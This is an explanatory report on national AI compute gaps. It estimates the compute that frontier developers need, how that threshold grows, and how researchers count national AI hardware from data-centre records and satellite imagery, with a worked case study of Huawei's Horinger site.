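# National Compute Gaps and a State's Chances of Reaching the AI Frontier

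## Why a state's chances at the frontier depend on compute

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI models are developed on very large collections of specialised chips, which few countries have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon–Anthropic site in Indiana.

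Most states that want their own leading model start with a shortage of hardware, and the size of that shortage is the national compute gap. A large gap fairly clearly makes success less likely. It is harder to say how much less likely, and the answer matters to any government weighing what it would lose by agreeing not to try.

### What the hardware does

An accelerator is a chip designed to do as many simple multiplications and additions as possible at the same time, because AI requires enormous numbers of them. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also have their own. Engineers call each multiplication or addition a floating-point operation, or FLOP. They rate a chip by how many FLOPs it can do per second, and measure the size of a job by the total number of FLOPs it takes.

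Training a frontier model on a single chip would take far too long. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that training ChatGPT would take about 288 years on one GPU of the sort in a high-end home computer. Dividing the work perfectly among the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used would cut this to ten or eleven days, but training takes longer in practice because the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. Developers therefore group them into a cluster, a set of machines with connections fast enough to work as one system. Based on figures in Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Frontier projects now use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according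 to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

A count of machines can mislead if it ignores their speed. In November 2022 China had 32% of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers and the United States had 25%, but the American machines supplied 44% of the combined performance and the Chinese machines 11% (OECD, 2023, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*). For AI chips, the usual correction is to count in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which suits AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

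The unit overstates what some hardware can do because it uses the peak performance on the specification sheet and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a system that excels at one type of task may do significantly worse at another.

Training produces a language model by adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a vast body of text. The number of operations grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data. Further rounds of training follow, for example on human ratings of the model's answers.

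Running a finished model is called inference. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands, and Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference rather than training. A state can therefore host a lot of hardware for answering its citizens' queries and still have no cluster free for a large training run.

Developing a frontier model also takes compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. As Epoch AI notes, the estimate covers one company in one year. But if other developers divide their spending in a similar way, a state that budgets only for the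 final training run will cover a small part of the compute it needs.

### Why compute matters more than the other ingredients

Developers have bought so much hardware because using more compute has improved their models. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to early 2023, and Sastry and colleagues put the total growth over those thirteen years at a factor of 350 million. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, for a total gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the growth therefore came from larger clusters and larger budgets, so a state's chances depend on its wealth and its access to chips.

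Researchers have measured the return on that spending by training a series of models of increasing size and plotting the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next word, against compute. The points tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. These "scaling laws" hold for a given design and are a poorer guide to any particular skill, which can appear quite suddenly as models grow. Some of this suddenness may be an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, where a nearly correct answer to a sum scores zero, but this is disputed. The AI researcher Rich Sutton made a longer historical argument in 2019, observing that, decade after decade, simple methods that could use more computation had overtaken methods built on hand-coded human knowledge.

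Compute seems nearly necessary for a state to reach the AI frontier, but far from sufficient. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. But progress also depends on ideas. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before, and good ideas can also get more out of the same hardware.

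Compute is also the ingredient that outsiders can most easily observe and withhold. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm almost for free once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control it. A chip, by contrast, can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user by disconnecting it. The supply of chips also depends on very few companies. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government with power over one of these firms can keep chips from a rival, and the United States has applied broad controls on advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

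Chips are easier to count and withhold than ideas, data or people, but neither counting nor withholding them is fully reliable. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are working on. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China despite the American export controls.

### What counts as the frontier

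The frontier is the capability of the best AI models at a given date, so it moves over time. Saying that a country will "reach" it doesn't specify how close the country has to come.

If reaching the frontier means leading the world, only one developer can do it at a time, barring ties. The chances of all states on any date therefore cannot add up to more than 100%, and a country with abundant hardware may still have poor odds because someone else has more. If matching the leader is enough, several states can succeed at once, though each needs something like the leader's resources.

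A state needs much less compute if it aims only to follow the frontier within a set number of months. The frontier threshold is the compute that one developer needs to be at the frontier on a given date. If the threshold doubles every *d* months, a state that may trail by *L* months needs less compute by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With the six-month doubling time of the years to 2023, a lag of six months halves the requirement, a lag of a year cuts it to a quarter, and a lag of two years cuts it to a sixteenth. At that rate, a country with a quarter of the compute for a leading run falls short by a factor of four if reaching the frontier means matching the leader, but has no shortfall if it means following within a year. The current rate may well differ, so these figures are only illustrative.

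A follower can save on experiments too. Epoch AI argues that if most of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A follower who could skip every experiment would need a tenth of the leader's research compute, based on the OpenAI figures for 2024. Nobody can skip them all, since leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and the true saving is uncertain. But an estimate of a state's chances is unclear unless it specifies how far the state may lag behind the leader. The sensible lag depends on what the state wants the model for. A military edge might require a model at least as good as the leader's, while many economic uses would not.

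### From universities to countries: the "compute divide"

Concern about who has enough compute began in the research world. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, introduced the term "compute divide" for the gap between large technology firms and non-elite universities. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated 2012 as a turning point, because a GPU-trained network's success in that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest surprised the field. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without that surprise. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per conference than estimated, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

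The split is well documented, but the evidence that compute caused it is thinner. Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of hardware from the wording of the papers, which showed the firms concentrating on deep learning. The same firms also had more data and could outbid universities for staff, which could also explain the split. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute divide coincided with a smaller presence of purely academic teams in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems. This finding is consistent with compute being the cause but does not settle the matter.

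Within months of the 2020 paper, the OECD was setting up a task force on national AI compute, led by Keith Strier, a vice president at Nvidia. In *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments*, Strier told VentureBeat that the dynamic between universities would repeat itself between nation-states, and that a prime minister would want to know how much AI infrastructure the country had, how it compared with others, and whether it was enough. The OECD report that followed in 2023 cited Ahmed and Wahed on the divide within countries and also described a divide between advanced and emerging economies. It found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute.

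Lehdonvirta and colleagues then wrote of a "global compute divide", which they explicitly compared to the divide between academia and industry. They sorted countries by the chips available in local public cloud data centres. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to inference, and the "Compute Desert" has none. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the labels were just an analogy to draw attention to global divisions. By June 2025 the phrase was common enough to appear in the title of an international panel, recorded by Digital Watch (2025) in *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*. The panel's moderator proposed an alliance for AI compute modelled on Gavi, the global vaccine alliance.

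In this wider use, the phrase covers both the complaint that people in poorer countries cannot use AI on their own terms and the separate complaint that their countries cannot train a leading model. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) treats them together. It argues that training costs above $100 million confine AI sovereignty to a handful of nations and corporations, and it proposes small specialised models that run on local hardware, including a farmer's phone in rural Kenya. Such models might help the farmer a lot, but they would barely change Kenya's chance of training a frontier model.

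A divide is also about how compute is distributed among states, while a compute gap is how far one state is below a rising threshold. A country can therefore move up the international ranking and still fall further behind the threshold.

### From hardware to odds

When a government agrees to forgo frontier AI, it gives up roughly the value of success multiplied by its chance of success. A state with very poor prospects may therefore be giving up little, even if success would be enormously valuable. Negotiators who misjudge that chance will also misjudge how much the state is giving up.

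A state's frontier odds are the probability that the state, or a developer under its control, trains a frontier model by a stated date. Estimating them starts with installed compute, which is all the working accelerators on the country's territory, whoever owns or uses them. Most of that hardware is used for something other than training frontier models. Even OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta at probably under half. Companies also don't always use the chips they own. For example, SpaceX rents out part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

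A state's prospects therefore depend on its usable compute, the amount that one project in the country could devote to developing a model, whether the chips are at home or rented abroad. The compute gap is the frontier threshold divided by the usable compute, so a state with a gap of ten has a tenth of what it needs. Estimating the state's odds from the gap also requires judging how much hardware it can add before the date in question, how far the threshold will have risen by then, and whether the people on the project could make good use of the chips if they had them.

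## How much compute a frontier developer needs

The size of a state's compute gap depends on how one measures the frontier threshold. One could count the operations in a leading model's final training run, the developer's whole fleet of chips (including those that run experiments and serve users), or that fleet's share of the world's AI compute. Counting only the final run can make the gap look less than a tenth as large as counting the fleet does.

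### The final training run

A standard rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model multiplies by every active weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network.

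The developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) lists the model at 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active at a time, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, so DeepSeek-V3 took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure about 18 times too high.

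Most leading developers now publish neither number, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried the benchmark method on models with known training compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI's Grok-3, from early 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3's figure is the largest on a list that stops in mid-2025, so later models may well have used more.

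Converting these totals into chips makes them easier to compare with a country's holdings. An H100 has a peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time below the peak. If we assume, for illustration, that each chip sustains a fifth of that rate, training in 100 days would take fewer than 1,000 H100s for DeepSeek-V3 and about 135,000 for Grok-3.

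By this measure, a state with 135,000 H100s would have had no gap in early 2025. But it would have had to know in advance which design and data to use, and get everything right the first time. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. They also made up a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI found this by comparing the spending the companies disclosed when they prepared to list on the stock market with the estimated cost of their published models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, while *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that a single frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

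### The developer's whole fleet

A better measure is the fleet that a developer has at its disposal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from May, contains estimates of this for five American developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI refined them in September:

| Developer | May estimate (H100e) | September median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
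| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 600,000–700,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure has the firmest basis because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts capacity into chips using the power that each chip needs. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and networking and other equipment bring this to about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100s. The newer Nvidia GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but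 has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides the equivalent of about 1,210 H100s.

Compute per megawatt therefore varies considerably with the age of the chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. On that assumption, OpenAI's fleet averages roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, so 1.9 GW comes to about 1.7 million H100e.

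The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure covers only computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely. If it also covers cooling and other building loads, the fleet could be up to 30% smaller. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Dividing this by typical rental prices and adjusting for growth during the year gives 1.64 million H100e, which provides some support for the power-based estimate.

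Anthropic's total rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per watt than Nvidia's latest, and arrives at 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic's main Amazon site, in Indiana, accounts for about 470,000 of these. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which seems low for a company with three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

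Epoch AI could estimate xAI's compute mostly by counting chips. The company's Colossus 1 site near Memphis had about 276,000 H100e, the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 278,000, and smaller sites and rented capacity added perhaps 30,000 to 120,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, which is slightly higher than the one in the table above, but the difference doesn't matter here.

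The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much closer to guesses. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were operating, and it has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed how much of each half served DeepMind and arrived at 46% overall, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but it uses a large part of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assigned about half of Meta's working chips to the company's frontier lab and described this split as rough and "vibe-sy".

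A state that only wants to develop a model needs less compute than a commercial developer has, since much of the developer's fleet serves paying customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, which leaves about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportion as its spending, about 60% of them, or 700,000 H100e, went to R&D. So a reasonable threshold for matching the leaders at the end of 2025 is roughly 700,000 to 900,000 H100e, or five to seven times what the Grok-3 run would have occupied.

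These are amounts that successful developers had, and someone might succeed with less. Epoch AI mentions the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive developers with fewer resources. A fleet of this size also doesn't guarantee success. Meta's lab had about a million H100e, and Epoch AI still described Meta in May 2026 as spending heavily to try to catch up.

### A share of the world's compute

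By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the running compute. xAI alone had about 4% if 16 million were running.

Measuring the threshold as a share of the world's compute shows that supply is limited. If a frontier developer needs about 10% of that compute, at most ten can exist at once, and a new entrant has to outbid existing customers for chips. A state with money but no claim on next year's chip production might have worse prospects than its budget suggests.

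However, a share is a misleading measure of the compute needed for training. Training a given model takes the same amount of compute no matter how many chips others buy. Shares matter only because the leaders use their extra chips to build better models, which raises the standard for everyone else. A state willing to trail the frontier by a year or two could do so with a shrinking share. It is therefore clearer to calculate a compute gap from the absolute size of the R&D fleet at a stated date, and to use the share to check whether a plan is physically possible.

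### A threshold that quadruples each year

OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled each year, while its power capacity only tripled because the chips became more efficient.

At this pace, a delay in getting chips can leave a government far behind. Suppose a government had ordered 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough to match a leader's R&D fleet at the time, and the chips took a year to arrive. If the leaders' fleets kept growing fourfold a year, the threshold would by then be about 3.2 million H100e, and the government would have a gap of four when its data centre opened.

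Evidence from 2026 suggests that growth has continued at roughly this rate. When Epoch AI published its documentation in September, it had no formal forecast for the end of the year, but it had a figure for SpaceX, which absorbed xAI. The Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year. SpaceX rented part of this to Anthropic, leaving about 1.1 million for its own lab, up from about 600,000 six months earlier. It was also due to rent 110,000 GPUs (probably about 280,000 H100e) to Google from October.

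Spending by the two largest independent developers is also rising quickly. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), not far below its $6.8 billion for all of 2025. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that, with newer chips, this would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million H100e.

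Both companies have much larger plans. Anthropic's share prospectus lists $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure, some of them in contracts lasting up to 20 years. OpenAI raised its planned compute spending from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These totals cover several years and depend on the companies' ability to pay, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much compute either company will have on a given date.

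Costs have risen more slowly than compute because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar. The hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI modelling cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion, and that of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion.

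This growth may not last. Developers have increased the compute in a run partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, presumably because chips and methods improve in the meantime, and expects frontier developers to reach this limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth. For total training compute to rise fourfold a year, for example, the rate of computation would also have to rise fourfold, instead of about 2.9-fold.

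World supply is the other constraint. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. In November 2026 it reported that world compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, so they could reach that share sooner. Either the two companies' growth will have to slow or the chip industry will have to expand faster, though investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. Extending the fourfold trend to 2030 probably gives too high a forecast, but the trend seems a sensible default for a state planning two years ahead.

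### What a government wants the compute for

Many governments buying chips do not intend to meet this threshold. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* distinguishes four possible purposes for national compute, each needing different amounts and kinds of hardware.

The least demanding option is specialised inference, which means running AI systems domestically when they are too sensitive or important to run abroad. A government might want this for confidential records, for managing the power grid, or for uses where even a short delay would cause problems, as in some factories. Secure data centres matter more here than the amount of compute. A country could go further and try to run all its inference domestically, so that nobody could cut off its supply. Leicht compares this to energy independence, except that AI output cannot be stored like oil and gas. The amount of compute needed is hard to predict,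 and the country would still have to import new chips and models.

Narrow training means training specialised models, either for uses such as defence or on confidential industrial data. It may take more or less compute than running models for the whole country, depending on how efficient inference becomes. Frontier training is much harder than any of these. Leicht argues that it takes huge amounts of compute and top-tier talent "to even stand a chance", and that nearly every ambitious attempt to catch up has failed, with xAI as the possible exception.

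In 2025, most national projects aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100e within 18 to 24 months. Leicht thought they were headed for a "No Man's Land", where they would not clearly serve any of the four purposes. xAI alone had more than 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and frontier fleets would have gone through at least one more round of growth before the projects were finished. The projects were therefore too small for frontier training from the start. They were not necessarily wasteful, since 100,000 H100e can do a great deal of inference.

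Leicht's scheme leaves little room for a general-purpose model that is well behind the frontier but still useful. Malagon and colleagues studied this possibility for Brazil and Mexico. They took a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, modelled on DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the cost of buying enough chips to finish it in 90 or 150 days. With H100s, the total was $8 million to $14 million. With the older A100, it was $19 million to $32 million, because the country would need several times as many chips. Electricity was a negligible part of the cost, and all the options were below their ceiling of $52 million, which they based on a Mexican programme for internet access.

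The H100 figures are probably too low. The study assumes that the chips sustain 55% of their peak 8-bit rate, and its formula gives about 350 H100s for the 90-day run, or about 750,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.79 million chip-hours for the real run. That run used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak computing speed but slower links between chips. With the chip-hours DeepSeek reported and the study's own hardware prices, the chips would cost about $33 million for a 150-day run and $55 million for a 90-day run. The study also leaves out staff, data and experiments.

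These corrections don't change its central point. A middle-income country could pay for the final training run of a usable model with tens of millions of dollars, but Malagon and colleagues say explicitly that such a model would not compete at the frontier. By the same measure, its training compute would be about 1/140 of Grok-3's.

### Do cheap Chinese training runs lower the threshold?

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. If a company can get close to the frontier for so little, a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips looks much too high. According to Malagon and colleagues, V3 beat every other open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a combined quality score and came within about 10 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took more than ten times as much compute to train as V3.

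But the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also omits the later training that turned the V3 base model into the reasoning model R1, released a month after V3. And because it is a notional rental price, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid to have a suitable cluster available.

Copying published methods could save a follower some of these experiments, but Epoch AI doubts that it can replace them, since MiniMax and Z.ai can read the published papers and still experiment heavily. This is decent evidence that copying has limits, but weaker evidence of what a follower strictly needs, since both companies may be experimenting to overtake their rivals.

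DeepSeek-V3 was cheap by the leaders' standards, even with experiments included. If its final run accounted for a tenth of its R&D compute spending, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $56 million, compared with the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025. Cheap runs are a good reason to set a much lower threshold for a state willing to stay well behind the frontier, but they don't show that it could match the leaders on a similar budget.

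## Estimating national compute from data centres

Measuring how far a state is from the frontier threshold requires knowing how many accelerators it has. The OECD found that governments lack good data on this, so outside researchers have tried to count accelerators one data centre at a time.

The broadest public attempt is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 "AI supercomputers" from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it had chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus, and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest such system at the time. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, so this threshold rose quickly, to about 2,000 H100e by March 2025.

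### Finding and counting the sites

Pilz and colleagues began by running automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, and added searches for individual countries. A language model then extracted the name of each cluster and any chip count from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and records of the hardware behind well-known AI models. Two Chinese-speaking analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong.

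The next step is to find the type and number of chips. Many announcements give both, but some are vague, such as Amazon's description of clusters of "more than 4,000" Nvidia A100s. Top500 entries usually list processor cores rather than chips, so the researchers divided the number of accelerator cores by the number on each chip. If an owner discloses only a site's electrical capacity, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) recommends estimating performance from the efficiency of the chips the site most likely uses. The number of chips and their peak speed then give the size of the cluster in H100e.

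The same cluster can appear more than once, under different names or at different stages of construction. A cluster gets a new entry if an upgrade raises its performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips, and the old entry must be excluded from the total once the upgrade is running. Pilz and colleagues also left out any entry with more than about a 25% chance of being a duplicate. This avoids double counting but probably makes the total too low, since most entries with a 30% chance of being duplicates, for example, are not duplicates.

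Their full list had 825 entries. They removed 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be a single cluster, 15 with weak evidence, and 113 that did not exist yet. They calculated national shares from the remaining 470, some of which dated from before 2019.

Finally, researchers assign each cluster to the country where it is located, which gives each country's installed compute. For example, the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru has the fifth-highest power capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, and all its compute counts towards Malaysia's total.

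### The American and Chinese shares

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded, and China had about 15%. They recorded 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true national totals were probably five to ten times these figures. If coverage was the same everywhere, the United States had roughly 4 million to 9 million H100e and China had 550,000 to 1.1 million.

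But coverage varied a lot between companies and chips. The dataset included 20% to 37% of all Nvidia H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It included about 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. Because so much is missing, a single large cluster can noticeably change a country's share. China's recorded share reached about 40% at the start of 2022 before falling, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this peak was real.

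Later versions of the dataset show a similar American lead. In May 2025, Epoch AI, which maintains the data, reported shares of about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. A later version had 786 clusters, of which 482 had a confirmed location and performance. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used those 482 to calculate shares of 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China. The Chinese figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 10% from customs records, but the match is weak evidence because the dataset is so incomplete.

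Epoch AI has since started a second database that covers fewer sites in more detail. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. A year later the database had 96 sites, and Epoch AI estimated that they held 46% of the total, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database is not a reliable guide to national shares, because its mix of countries partly reflects where Epoch AI's researchers have looked. They started with the largest American sites and are still expanding abroad, where they accept smaller ones.

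### A worked example: Huawei's Horinger data centre

Web searches can only find clusters that someone has written about. When owners disclose little, researchers can use satellite images to fill some of the gaps. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China.

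AI chips produce so much heat that their buildings usually need large cooling units on the roof or alongside. These units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Horinger campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it, which left four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones.

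They then worked out how much computing equipment the cooling could support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features visible in the images, such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

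The four Horinger buildings came to 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to about 216 MW by applying the reported occupancy rate for server racks in the surrounding development zone, about 76%. Only three of the buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks in the images where fans were turning. These three have about 170 MW. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in late December.

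Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after Huawei sells them. On this basis, 170 MW would power about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 1,500 watts per chip. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak performance of an H100, so the 910Cs are worth about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

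Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which has about 1.11 million H100e. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

The occupancy rate seems one of the weaker assumptions, because it is an average for an area that may include many ordinary data centres. If Huawei has filled its AI buildings completely, the estimate rises to about 107,000 H100e. The cooling model is another source of error. Epoch AI thinks the model's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In test cases the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook another kind of cooler for cooling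 towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building.

Outsiders would have some trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres, but it sells its results to companies.

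The 7% figure compares two sites, so it can't be used as the ratio of the two countries' total compute. Cottier and Bye think at least two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the United States has several sites with more than 600,000 H100e. The figure is still decent evidence that China has nothing close to the largest American sites, because a broad search of the main Chinese hubs found no site comparable to Colossus 2.

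### Gigawatts or H100-equivalents

The gap between these two sites looks much smaller when measured by electrical power. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, 18% of Colossus 2's 946 MW, but only 7% as much computing performance. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, partly because American export controls have held Huawei back. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2.

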